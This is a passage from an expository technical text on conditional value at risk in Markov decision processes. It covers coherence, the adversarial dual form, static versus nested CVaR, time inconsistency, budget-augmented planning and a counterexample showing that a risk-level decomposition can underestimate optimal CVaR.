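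For route B at α = 0.05, a budget of 0 gives 183, any budget from 5 to 60 gives 88, and a budget of 100 gives 120. The value stays at 88 between 5 and 60 because exactly 5 per cent of trips exceed the budget, so any increase in the budget is offset by an equal decrease in the penalty for exceeding it. VaR is the lowest budget in this range, as Rockafellar and Uryasev prove for the general case.

The formula is mainly useful for choosing between policies. A planner can minimise over the policy and z together and get the CVaR without first computing the VaR. For a fixed z, the expression is the mean of a modified cost, which the planner can estimate by averaging over sample runs. In portfolio selection, Rockafellar and Uryasev turn the problem into a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes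 that CVaR is tractable in single-stage problems but that the usual Bellman equation fails for it when decisions are sequential.

### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk ρ ought to have. For random costs X and Y, they are:

- Monotonicity: if X never exceeds Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Translation: adding a fixed cost k to every outcome adds k to the risk.
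- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so combining two risks never creates extra risk.

VaR violates subadditivity, since the VaR of a total cost can exceed the sum of the individual VaRs. Suppose a delivery company sends two vans along route B on different days, so that their jams are independent. At α = 0.05 each van has a VaR of 5, so subadditivity would require the VaR of their total cost to be at most 10. But the total exceeds 10 whenever at least one van meets a jam, which has probability 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent. This is above the 5 per cent level, so the VaR of the total is 65, a risk that checking each van separately would miss.

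The CVaR of the two vans together is about 124, below the sum of their separate CVaRs, 176. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that CVaR has all four properties of a coherent risk measure, so the sum of limits on the CVaR of the parts is always a valid limit on the CVaR of the whole. Other measures are coherent too, including the worst case and the mean, though few people who worry about rare disasters would accept the mean.

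### An adversary with a budget

CVaR has a second formula, the dual form, which looks quite different. An adversary may multiply the probability of each outcome ω by a factor ξ(ω) between 0 and 1/α, as long as the new probabilities still sum to 1. The CVaR is the highest mean cost the adversary can reach:

CVaR_α(C) = max { E[ξC] : 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α, E[ξ] = 1 }.

At α = 0.05 the adversary can multiply a probability by at most 20. On route B it raises the probability of the 200 from 1 to 20 per cent and that of the 60 from 4 to 80 per cent, so the probability of a clear trip falls to zero. The mean is then 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 60 = 88, the same as before.

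The dual form also explains the switch at α = 0.83, where the largest factor is about 1.2. If jams are 1.2 times as common as the table says, B's mean cost is 10. Choosing A at α = 0.05 protects a driver even if jams are up to 20 times as common as the table says. It doesn't protect against outcomes the table gives zero probability, because multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends this to Markov decision processes. At every step, an adversary multiplies the transition probabilities by factors whose product along any run must not exceed 1/α. The highest mean discounted cost under this budget equals the CVaR of the discounted cost. A policy with a low CVaR is therefore also robust to model errors that stay within the budget over the whole run.

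On route B, the adversary uses its whole budget of 20 to make the jam certain. It then can't raise the chance that the jam costs 200, so the mean cost is 88. If it had a new factor of 20 at each step, as in some robust Markov decision processes, it could make the 200 certain as well. Chow and colleagues describe such step-by-step models as very conservative for this reason.

The equality holds only if the adversary can react to everything that has happened in the run, but in the notation of Chow and colleagues the factors depend only on the current step's transition. For example, with two fair coin tosses that each have a cost of 1 on heads, the CVaR of the total cost at α = 0.75 is 1.33. An adversary who must set the odds of the second toss without knowing the result of the first can reach a mean of only 1.17.

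In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) implement the adversary with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into data through many small corrections. They train the model to generate whole runs of a simulated robot, and at each correction they push the run towards lower reward. They divide the factor 1/α equally among the corrections, so with α = 0.05 and a hundred corrections, each may contribute a factor of about 1.03. The policy then learns from these deliberately bad but plausible runs.

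Foffano and colleagues tested the method, AD-RRL, on five standard robot-control tasks. In the unchanged simulator, it had the highest average return on three tasks and tied for the maximum on a fourth. On the fifth, it came slightly behind PolyGRAD, the method it builds on. AD-RRL averaged 4,358 on the two-legged Walker, compared with 3,489 for PolyGRAD. On Cheetah it averaged 4,126 to PolyGRAD's 3,879, a less convincing difference because PolyGRAD's standard error was 626. When the researchers changed masses, friction or gravity after training, AD-RRL usually did better than the alternatives, but in some tasks its returns fell sharply under extreme changes. They suspect that the generated runs stay too close to the original physics, as one would expect when the adversary can only reweight runs that are possible under the model. Because these results are averages over runs, they are better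 evidence of robustness to changed physics than of a lower tail cost.

### Where other measures disagree

Wang and Chapman list several other ways to express an aversion to risk, including expected utility, penalties on variance and limits on probabilities. To see the differences, suppose another route, D, costs 5 on 95 per cent of trips and 90 on the rest. Its jams are slightly worse on average than B's, but none costs 200.

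| Measure | Route B | Route D | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.15 | 9.25 | B |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 88 | 90 | B |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 31.2 | 27.8 | D |
| Exponential objective at λ = 0.01 | 13.6 | 11.5 | D |
| Entropic value at risk at α = 0.05 | 156 | 90 | D |
| Probability of a cost above 100 | 1% | 0 | D |

CVaR agrees with the mean here because it is the mean of the outcomes in the tail. The 200 affects CVaR only through its size and probability.

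Variance penalties penalise unexpectedly low costs as well as unexpectedly high ones. Suppose a road costs 9 on nine days out of ten and nothing on the tenth. It costs less than route A every day, and its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 9, compared with 10 for A. But its mean plus one standard deviation is 8.1 + 2.7 = 10.8, so a driver who minimised that sum would take A. Sarykalin and colleagues say the sum isn't a coherent risk measure because it fails monotonicity in this way. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that minimising VaR, CVaR or variance selects the same portfolio when losses are normally distributed and the required average return is binding. Safety designers can seldom rely on this result, because rare disasters skew the distribution of costs.

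**The exponential objective**, an older compromise between the mean and the worst case, penalises large costs more than proportionally. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) traces its use in Markov decision processes to Howard and Matheson in 1972. Unlike CVaR, it lacks positive homogeneity, so a change of units can change the decision. At λ = 0.01, route B scores 13.6 and route A scores 10, so the driver takes A. If the driver records the same costs in tens without adjusting λ, B scores 0.94 and A scores 1, so the driver takes B.

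The exponential objective keeps an exact recursion on the ordinary states. But *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) reports that the number of samples needed to find the best policy with this objective grows exponentially with the length of a run, while CVaR can have more favourable rates.

**Entropic value at risk** (EVaR) removes the dependence on units by choosing λ afresh for each distribution:

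EVaR_α(C) = inf over λ > 0 of (1/λ) log( E[exp(λC)]/α ).

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists EVaR and CVaR as coherent, and VaR and the exponential objective as not coherent. EVaR also has an adversary, but its budget limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original probabilities to log(1/α) instead of capping each factor. At α = 0.05, this adversary can raise the probability of the 200 on route B from 1 to about 76 per cent, compared with 20 per cent under CVaR. The EVaR budget allows every change the CVaR adversary can make, so EVaR is never lower than CVaR. EVaR is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who finds CVaR too lenient about the far end of the tail, though a driver may find it too severe.

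Sarykalin and colleagues note that limiting the probability of failure is equivalent to limiting VaR. Such a limit treats all costs above the threshold alike. If a designer allows at most a 1 per cent chance of a cost above 100, Route B meets this limit, but a road that costs 110 on 2 per cent of trips and 5 on the rest does not. Yet that road's CVaR at α = 0.05 is 47, about half of Route B's.

Ignoring the severity of failures does no harm when all failures are equally bad. If a crash has a cost of 1 and every other outcome has a cost of 0, the CVaR is the crash probability divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, limiting the CVaR is equivalent to limiting the crash probability. With graded costs, a limit on the CVaR still limits the probability of high costs, but the reverse does not hold. For example, if the CVaR at α = 0.05 is at most 100, then at most 5 per cent of runs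 have a cost above 100.

### Choosing α

The definition of CVaR does not set α. Rockafellar and Uryasev name 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01 (in the convention used here) as the usual levels, but these come from custom in finance. The choice hardly matters for the two original routes, since A is preferable at any α below 0.83. It does matter between B and D, because B has the lower CVaR at α = 0.05 but D has the lower CVaR at any level from 0.01 to about 0.047.

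Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that CVaR changes continuously with α. This means the two routes have almost the same CVaR near the level where the preference switches, so setting α slightly above or below that level makes little difference to the CVaR of the preferred route. VaR, however, can jump after a small change in α, as Route B's does from 5 at α = 0.05 to 60 at α = 0.049.

The dual form also helps a designer justify a choice of α by relating it to error in the estimated probabilities. For the robust driver with 1,000 recorded trips, the upper limit on the probability of the 200 was 1.6 times the estimate. An α of about 0.6 allows for that much error, which is a reason to set α at least that low. How much lower to set it depends on how strongly the designer wants to avoid bad outcomes that the model predicts correctly.

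The more serious objection is that an average over the tail can still give too little weight to a catastrophe. An outcome with probability p below α enters the average with weight p/α. Suppose route A now has a one-in-a-million chance of a crash that costs 100,000. At α = 0.05, the crash adds 2 to the CVaR, bringing it to 12, so the driver still prefers A to a road that costs 13 every day. The mean rises by only 0.1, so CVaR is twenty times as sensitive to the crash as the mean is, but that may still not be enough.

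Lowering α helps, as does using several levels. Rockafellar and Uryasev show how to impose CVaR limits at several levels at once, and Sarykalin and colleagues suggest a weighted mixture of CVaRs at different levels. A limit of 100 at both α = 0.05 and α = 0.01 excludes route B, whose worst 1 per cent of trips cost 200, and admits D. But outcomes much rarer than the smallest level are still averaged with milder ones.

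Smaller levels also depend on the part of the distribution the designer knows least about. Sarykalin and colleagues warn that CVaR can do worse than VaR on new data when the tail is badly modelled. If the worst jam on B really costs 300 instead of 200, the CVaR at α = 0.05 is 108, not 88, while the VaR stays at 5. VaR ignores the tail, so errors there don't change it, but it also doesn't reflect the greater danger to the driver. If a particular outcome must never occur and some policy can avoid it, forbidding it outright is better than searching for an α small enough for that outcome to affect the objective.

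## Risk of the whole run versus risk at each step

A trip on either of the two routes has one total cost, so CVaR can apply only to the distribution of that cost. A longer run has a cost at every step, and a designer has to decide whether to apply CVaR to the total cost of the run, the remaining cost from each step onward, or the cost of a single step in steady operation. These three objectives can lead to different policies at the same α.

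### Where to apply CVaR

Static CVaR treats the run as a single gamble and judges it once, from the start. The objective is to choose the policy that minimises

CVaR_α(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …).

Static risk protects against runs with a high total loss, and a small loss at one step can make up for a large loss at another. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that static risk is closer to how people understand risk in practice.

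Nested CVaR, also called iterated CVaR, applies CVaR afresh at every step to the cost still to come:

N^π(s) = CVaR_α( c(s, π(s), s′) + γ N^π(s′) ).

This is the Bellman equation with the CVaR over the random next state s′ in place of the mean. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) derives recursions of this kind and shows that value iteration solves them. Since the recursion uses only the current state, the agent doesn't need to remember past costs. Nested CVaR protects against bad outcomes from every state the agent might reach, including states it reaches only after good luck.

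Static and nested CVaR can differ greatly. Suppose a driver on route B first learns whether there is a jam, and later whether it costs 60 or 200. At α = 0.05, B's static CVaR is 88, but its nested CVaR is 200, because under nesting the adversary can multiply probabilities by up to 20 again at each step, which is enough to make both the jam and the cost of 200 certain. If the driver learned the whole cost in one step, the nested CVaR would also be 88.

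Nested CVaR depends on when information arrives, so two policies with the same distribution of total reward can have different nested CVaRs. *RA-PbRL* (2024) gives an example in which both policies have a static CVaR of 0.41, but their nested CVaRs are 0.33 and 0.36.

Long-run CVaR ignores totals altogether. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* defines it as the average, over an endless run, of each step's own CVaR. For costs, this is

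lim (1/T) [ CVaR_α(c₀) + CVaR_α(c₁) + … + CVaR_α(c_{T−1}) ] as T → ∞.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under suitable conditions the long-run CVaR equals the CVaR of one step's cost once the system has reached a steady state. They apply it to machine replacement and energy storage, where an operator wants costly periods to be few and mild.

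Wang and colleagues point out a drawback of long-run CVaR, which is that it doesn't distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters. Suppose a machine costs 100 on 5 per cent of days and nothing on the rest. Its long-run CVaR at α = 0.05 is 100, whether the bad days are independent or fill whole ten-day blocks. The static CVaR of a ten-day block's total is about 225 if the bad days are independent and 1,000 if they fill whole blocks. An operator who could survive two bad days but not ten would need the static version.

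### A gamble after a loss

Static CVaR has an odd effect on the policy. An example is a two-step run with no discounting, judged at α = 0.6. The first step costs 0 or 100 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. Either way, the agent then reaches the same state, where it can accept a certain cost of 20 or take a gamble that costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1.

If the agent always pays, half of the runs cost 120 and half cost 20. The worst 60 per cent are all the runs that cost 120 and a fifth of those that cost 20, so the static CVaR is (0.5 × 120 + 0.1 × 20)/0.6, or about 103.3. If it always gambles, 5 per cent of runs cost 200, 50 per cent cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, so the static CVaR is (0.05 × 200 + 0.5 × 100)/0.6 = 100.

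An agent that remembers the first cost can do better. If it pays 20 after a good start and gambles after a loss, the static CVaR is

(0.05 × 200 + 0.45 × 100 + 0.1 × 20)/0.6 = 95.

| After a first cost of 0 | After a first cost of 100 | Mean | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | 70 | 103.3 | 103.3 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Pay | Gamble | 65 | 95 | 100.6 |
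| Gamble | Pay | 65 | 108.3 | 102.8 |

A policy that looks only at the current state must treat both cases alike, so its CVaR can't be below 100. Choosing randomly between paying and gambling doesn't help, because the CVaR of a mixture is never below the average of the separate CVaRs. The optimal policy for static CVaR therefore depends on history, even though neither the gamble nor the certain payment changes with the first cost.

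The best policy also takes more risk after an early loss than after a good start. The worst 60 per cent of runs include every run with an early loss, and these account for 50 of the 60 percentage points. All of their outcomes count towards the average, so after a loss the agent should minimise the mean and take the gamble, which costs 10 on average, rather than pay 20. The remaining 10 points are the worst fifth of the runs with a good start. The gamble costs 50 on average in its worst fifth, so after a good start the agent should pay.

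A cap on the worst-case cost had the opposite effect, making the driver more careful after an expensive bridge. CVaR has no such cap, so once a run is certain to be in the tail, extra risk affects the objective only through the mean.

### Plans that the agent would not keep

Suppose the agent adopts the best plan and the first step costs 0. Under the plan, the agent should now accept a certain cost of 20. But if it reapplies CVaR at α = 0.6 to the remaining cost, the gamble scores 0.1 × 100/0.6, or about 16.7, so it abandons the plan and gambles. It also gambles if the first step costs 100, because that cost adds the same amount to both options. Always gambling gives a static CVaR of 100, compared with 95 for the best plan.

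This is time inconsistency. In *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, Zhang and Godin (2026) define time consistency by comparing two plans with the same costs up to some step. If the first plan is at least as risky as the second from then on in every case, it must also be at least as risky from the start. Static CVaR with a fixed α breaks this rule. From the second step, always gambling looks better than the best plan after a good start and exactly as good after a loss, but it looks worse from the start.

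The inconsistency can also run in the opposite direction, making the agent more cautious than its original plan. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an example with α = 0.1 in which the agent has a 0.1 probability of entering a bad branch, where it chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble. The gamble loses 2 with probability 0.1 and gains 1 otherwise. At the start, the bad branch makes up exactly the worst tenth of runs, so the plan is to take the gamble for its mean gain of 0.7. Once in the bad branch, an agent that re-applies α = 0.1 evaluates the gamble only by its possible loss of 2, so it chooses the certain 0.

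Gagne and Dayan describe two ways to avoid the problem. In precommitment, the agent keeps judging the whole run from its start, which it can do by resetting α after each step to the fraction of the remaining distribution that belongs to the original tail. In the two-step run, α goes from 0.6 to 0.2 after a good start and to 1 after a loss, and the average of the two new levels is still 0.6. Nested CVaR instead keeps α fixed and evaluates each step using the values that later steps will use. A nested agent in the same run always gambles and has no reason to change its plan partway through.

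### Keeping track of the budget

An agent can't consult a separate rule for every possible history of a long run. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) shows that it only needs one extra number, a budget that shrinks as costs come in. Adding this budget to the state gives the same kind of cost-augmented state that kept the driver within the cap.

Their starting point is Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula. The lowest static CVaR that any policy can reach is

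min over z of { z + (1/α) · min over π of E[max(C − z, 0)] }.

The inner problem fixes a budget z and looks for the policy with the smallest expected excess over it. This is an ordinary mean, so it has a Bellman equation, provided that the state includes the budget. After a step that costs c, the excess of the whole run over z equals γ times the excess of the remaining run over a new budget

z′ = (z − c)/γ.

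The division by γ is there because the remaining costs are discounted from the new step. If U(s, z) is the smallest expected excess from state s with budget z, then

U(s, z) = minₐ γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s′, (z − c(s, a, s′))/γ).

When the run ends, the excess is the amount overspent, or zero if any budget is left. The pair (s, z) contains everything the agent needs to know about the past. An outer search then finds the best initial budget.

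In the two-step run, take z = 20. After a good start, the remaining budget is 20. Paying leaves no excess, while gambling has an expected excess of 0.1 × 80 = 8, so the agent pays. After a loss, the remaining budget is −80. Paying brings the excess to 100, while gambling brings it to 90 on average, so the agent gambles. The expected excess over the whole run is 0.5 × 90 = 45, and the formula gives 20 + 45/0.6 = 95.

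| Initial budget z | After a good start | After a loss | Expected excess | z + excess/0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gamble | Gamble | 60 | 100 |
| 10 | Gamble | Gamble | 54.5 | 100.8 |
| 20 | Pay | Gamble | 45 | 95 |
| 50 | Pay | Gamble | 30 | 100 |
| 100 | Either | Gamble | 5 | 108.3 |

An outer search that starts at z = 0 and only moves downhill would stop there and return 100, because a small increase in z makes the result worse. Bäuerle and Ott note that the function of z is generally not convex, and that each value of z requires solving a whole decision problem. The budget is also continuous, which adds to the computation.

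In a test of the method, a gambler starts with 5 units and plays five rounds, each with an 80 per cent chance of winning the amount bet. At α = 0.877, the best policy bets everything every time and ends with either 0 or 160. At α = 0.025, it never bets and keeps the 5. At values of α in between, the policies give up some possible winnings for a smaller chance of ruin.

Bäuerle and Ott also use the budget to address the objection of time inconsistency. A decision maker could set the level of caution by choosing z instead of α, and minimise the expected excess over z. After each step, the rest of the plan is still optimal for the remaining budget. In the two-step run, an agent that has 20 left after a good start has no reason to gamble. The inconsistency arises only if the agent discards the budget and goes back to the original α.

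### Which version suits safety?

Du and colleagues argue for nested CVaR where a catastrophe is fatal. They say that optimizing static CVaR favors actions that do better in general but may be more likely to reach a catastrophic state. This is acceptable in finance, where a bad outcome means a higher cost. But an unmanned helicopter's sensors or controls may fail at any moment, and they want a policy that avoids a crash even if they do. They make the same case for clinical treatment. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) repeats the argument.

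Their clinical example doesn't support it, because of an arithmetic error. With the probabilities and costs they give, static CVaR is 0.43 for the riskier treatment and 0.2 for the safer one, so the safer one is better under both objectives. Route B is a better illustration. Compared with a road that costs 100 every day, B has a lower static CVaR at α = 0.05 (88 versus 100) but a higher nested CVaR (200 versus 100). If the 200 represents a fatal collision, minimizing nested CVaR means taking the road where one never happens.

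The usual objection to nesting is that it compounds pessimism. Gagne and Dayan extend their example so that a loss of 5 can follow a series of unlikely transitions. Even from halfway through the run, this loss has only a one in a thousand chance of occurring, but the nested agent at α = 0.1 accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid it. This happens because the CVaR at each step treats the unlikely transition as certain and passes the result back to the step before.

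Small risks add up in a similar way. Gagne and Dayan's *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) considers a chain of stages that each gain 1 with probability 0.9 and lose 1 otherwise. With four stages and α = 0.1, the nested value is a loss of 4, which happens in one run out of ten thousand. The static CVaR is a gain of about 0.9, because several losses in the same run are rare. For any α below 0.2, adding another of these favourable stages worsens the nested value.

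A second objection is that a nested score has no clear meaning in terms of the total return. Muni and colleagues say that it need not measure the tail of the total return and that the resulting policies tend to be harder to interpret. The thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) also describes nested measures as hard to interpret and pessimistic. Even *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025), which uses a nested measure, calls it the more conservative approach.

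Nested CVaR isn't always more conservative than static CVaR, which weakens the case for using it against fatal outcomes. Suppose one machine has a 5 per cent chance of a fatal crash in each of two stages, while another has an 8 per cent chance in the first stage and none in the second. The first machine crashes in 9.75 per cent of runs and the second in 8 per cent. If a crash counts as a loss of 1 and ends the run, the static CVaRs at α = 0.1 are 0.975 and 0.8, so minimising static CVaR correctly selects the second machine. The nested CVaRs are 0.75 and 0.8, so minimising nested CVaR selects the first machine, even though it crashes more often.

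Nested CVaR at α = 0.1 raises a 5 per cent chance of a crash at each step to 50 per cent, as Gagne and Dayan show for a chain with a constant risk of death. After two such steps, a quarter of the runs survive. Static CVaR multiplies the total crash probability by ten, so almost none survive. Nested CVaR gives more weight than static CVaR to disasters that need several unlucky steps in a row, and less weight to those that can strike at any one of many steps.

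Nested planning can also discourage an agent from finding out about a danger. *Depth or Description?* (2026) tested a planner that can gather information before it acts. Information makes the expected future cost vary, because the news may be good or bad, and the nested objective penalises that variation. At a mild level of risk aversion, the planner gathered less information and took the bold action without protection. Nesting improved the tail of the results only at the stricter level of risk aversion, where it also lowered the mean.

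Zhang and Godin compared trained policies of both kinds. Their agents sell an option, a contract that pays the buyer if a basket of four bank shares ends the year above a set price. They then trade the shares daily to offset what they may owe. At α = 0.05, the CVaR of the final loss was 4.16 for the static policy and between 4.84 and 5.37 for six versions of the nested policy. The nested policies also lost about 1.1 on average, while the static policy gained 0.2.

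However, when Zhang and Godin tested the same policies on options with only four months to run, the nested policies had CVaRs of 3.58 to 3.81 and the static policy had 4.60. The static policy did well on the task it was trained for, a full year judged from the first day, but did worse than the nested policies when the run began closer to the end. The nested objective's risk estimates were 6.6 to 8.4 times the static policy's CVaR, so they would be poor forecasts of losses.

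Precommitment has a drawback of its own, which is clearest in a gridworld from Gagne and Dayan's first paper. An agent can move right towards a goal worth 3 or left to quit at a loss of 2. Either move may push it down towards a lava pit with a penalty of 15, and moving right is twice as likely to do so. At α = 0.18, the precommitted agent heads for the goal from every square, even in the bottom row beside the pit, where it would have tried to quit if it had started there with the same α. An agent that re-applies α = 0.18 at each step sets off for the goal but turns back once pushed down, while the nested agent tries to quit from the start.

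The precommitted agent's policy gives the best average over the worst 18 per cent of runs as judged from the start, and turning back would make that average worse. This is a good reason to keep going if the costs are sums of money that belong to one owner, but a weaker one if the later risk falls on somebody else, such as a passenger who boards a vehicle after an expensive delay and has no interest in what the trip has cost so far.

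The choice therefore depends on the safety requirement. Static CVaR directly expresses a limit on the chance or average severity of disaster over a whole run, but the agent has to keep track of its budget. Nested CVaR fits better if every state along the way must be acceptable as a fresh starting point, although its score is neither a crash probability nor an average of bad totals.

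## Why optimal CVaR policies are hard to compute

Value iteration on the ordinary states finds the best policy for the mean (α = 1), for the worst case (α near 0) and for nested CVaR at any α. It does not work for static CVaR when α is between those two extremes.

At α = 1, every run through a state counts toward the CVaR, and near α = 0 only the worst run through it can. At α = 0.5, the worst half of all runs counts, which might include every run through one state and a tenth of those through another. These shares depend on what the policy does in other states, so a planner can't evaluate a state on its own.

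### The price of a larger state

Bäuerle and Ott's method adds the remaining budget to the state, which makes the recursion exact but gives the planner many more states. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) bound the increase in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*. If every step's cost is a whole number between −K and K, the accumulated cost over T steps has at most 2KT + 1 possible values, so the number of states grows by at most that factor. For example, a delivery problem with 1,000 possible junctions, 100 steps and step costs of 0 to 60 whole minutes has about 6 million cost-augmented states. Recording the costs in whole seconds raises that to about 360 million.

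An algorithm of this kind is pseudopolynomial. Its running time grows moderately with the size of the numbers, but each extra digit of precision multiplies the work by ten. If the costs are not whole numbers, the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with T. Discounting has this effect even when each step's cost is either 0 or 1. With γ = 0.95, no two sequences of these costs have the same discounted total, so 20 steps produce more than a million possible totals.

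In practice, a planner rounds the budget to a grid. With γ = 0.95, step costs from 0 to 10 and α = 0.05, rounding to a grid of width h changes the expected excess by at most 9.5h over a whole run. The minimisation formula multiplies this error by 1/α = 20, so the CVaR can be off by up to 190h. To guarantee the CVaR to within 1, the planner needs 190 grid points per unit of cost, or 38,000 for each ordinary state, because the budgets that matter run from 0 to 200. At α = 0.01 it needs 190,000 for each state. This is a worst-case bound and a coarser grid will often do, but the possible size of the grid explains why researchers looked for something smaller to add to the state.

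### Carrying the risk level instead

The risk-level decomposition replaces the accumulated cost with the current level α, which always lies between 0 and 1. Its basis is a formula by Pflug and Pichler. If the next state is s with probability pₛ, then

CVaR_α(C) = max over ζ of Σₛ ζₛ · CVaR_{αζₛ/pₛ}(C | s),

where the weights ζₛ sum to 1 and none exceeds pₛ/α. This is the adversary from the dual form of CVaR again, and ζₛ is the new probability it gives to state s. A state that the adversary makes more likely gets a higher level, because more of its runs belong to the tail. Gagne and Dayan's precommitment resets the level in the same way.

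Chow and colleagues turned this formula into a planning method in 2015. Their recursion stores a value for every pair of state and level, and picks the action with the lowest value in each pair. This seemed to have two advantages over using the budget. The same grid of levels between 0 and 1 suits every problem, whatever its costs, and a single computation was supposed to give the best policy for every starting level.

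Many researchers adopted the method. Stanko and Macek built an accelerated version, Jin and colleagues used it to plan the motion of automated vehicles, and Rigter and colleagues extended it to handle both chance and incomplete knowledge of the environment. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) then showed that the method does not always find the best policy, however fine the grid.

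### A counterexample with two states

Their counterexample has only one decision. Costs here are 100 minus the original rewards, and α = 0.5. A run starts in state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. In s₂ the cost is 90. In s₁ the agent chooses between a₁, which has a cost of 150 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, and a₂, which always has a cost of 100.

If the agent takes a₁, 20 per cent of all runs cost 150. The worst half consists of these and another 30 per cent of all runs, which cost 90, so the CVaR is (0.2 × 150 + 0.3 × 90)/0.5 = 114. If it takes a₂, the worst half consists of the runs that cost 100, so the CVaR is 100. Choosing at random can't improve on this, so the best possible CVaR is 100.

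In the decomposition, the adversary can give s₁ any new probability ζ between 0 and 1. With these numbers, the level in s₁ is also ζ. The table shows the adversary's weighted total for each action.

| ζ | Total with a₁ | Total with a₂ | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 114 | 94 | 94 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 0.8 | 78 | 98 | 78 |
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 60 |

Against an agent that always takes a₁, the adversary does best at ζ = 0.4 and reaches 114. Against a₂, it does best at ζ = 1 and reaches 100. Both values are correct. But the recursion of Chow and colleagues picks the better action separately for each ζ before finding the worst ζ. It therefore returns 96, the highest number in the last column, which is a CVaR that no policy achieves.

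The recursion wrongly swaps a minimum and a maximum. The true problem is to minimise over policies the maximum over ζ, so the agent commits to a policy and the adversary responds. The recursion instead maximises over ζ the minimum over actions, so the agent responds to the adversary. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the recursion can underestimate the optimal cost but never overestimate it. In reality the agent could not respond to ζ, because ζ is a weight in the calculation and not an event the agent might observe.

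A planner can still find the best policy when the recursion computes the wrong CVaR. At ζ = 0.6 the two actions tie, and a planner that chooses a₂ has found the best policy. But suppose s₁ also offers a₃, which costs 101 with probability 0.6 and 80 otherwise. Choosing a₃ gives a CVaR of (0.3 × 101 + 0.2 × 90)/0.5 = 96.6, the lowest of the three. The recursion never selects it, because a₂ has a lower total than a₃ for every positive ζ up to 0.6, and a₁ does for every ζ above that. The planner's policy therefore has a CVaR of 100 or 114, while the computed value is still 96.

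Hau and colleagues give a similar example with three actions, in terms of reward. At α = 0.5, the recursion returns a CVaR of 100 and selects an action whose true CVaR is 0, although another action has a CVaR of 50. Raising a single reward can make the loss arbitrarily large.

### The evaluation gap

The counterexample shows that the method fails but does not identify which policies are evaluated incorrectly. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, look for the cause in how the recursion evaluates a policy. The recursion returns a rule that assigns an action to each pair of state and level. An agent that follows the rule starts at level α and updates the level after each step, using the factors the recursion computed. The CVaR evaluation gap is the difference between the value the recursion assigns to this rule and the CVaR the agent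 actually obtains. Godbout and Durand prove that, for costs, the recursion can underestimate the CVaR but never overestimate it, and underestimation is the more dangerous error in a safety application.

In the original example with two actions, the rule is to take a₂ in s₁ at levels up to 0.6 and a₁ at higher levels. Starting from α = 0.5, the level in s₁ becomes 0.6, so the agent always takes a₂. Its true CVaR is 100, which the adversary reaches by setting ζ = 1. But in the recursion, ζ = 1 also raises the level in s₁ to 1, where the rule prescribes a₁ and the total falls to 60. The adversary can therefore reach only 96 in the recursion, even though the agent never takes a₁.

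Godbout and Durand turn this conflict into an exact test of whether the gap is zero. The test uses the factors by which the adversary would reweight complete runs to reach the true CVaR. The gap is zero if, for at least one optimal set of these factors, every partial history can be given a level so that three conditions hold: the levels produce the right total factor for each run, they respect the adversary's limits at every step, and the rule prescribes, at those levels, the actions that the agent took. In the example, the true factors require level 1 in s₁, but the agent's action requires a level of at most 0.6. If a policy ignores the level, the last condition always holds and the recursion evaluates the policy correctly.

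Hau and colleagues also disprove the claim that a single policy can be optimal for every starting level. In their three-action example, the best action in s₁ is a₂ for α below 0.375, a₃ for α between 0.375 and 0.6875, and a₁ for α above 0.6875. The best action therefore differs at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but the agent arrives in s₁ with a level of 0.5 in all three cases. A single deterministic rule would have to assign three different actions to the same state and level. A better algorithm can't fix this, because the state and level don't contain the information that the agent needs.

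Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each α of interest. A planner that tracks the budget can instead use one table for every α, as long as it fills in the table for the whole grid of budgets and not just for those it can reach from one starting point. This works because the recursion for the expected excess does not contain α, which matters only when the planner chooses the initial budget. It is less clear whether the risk-level method can be fixed for a single α. Godbout and Durand leave open whether every history-dependent policy has a level-based version without a gap.

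### What the refutation leaves standing

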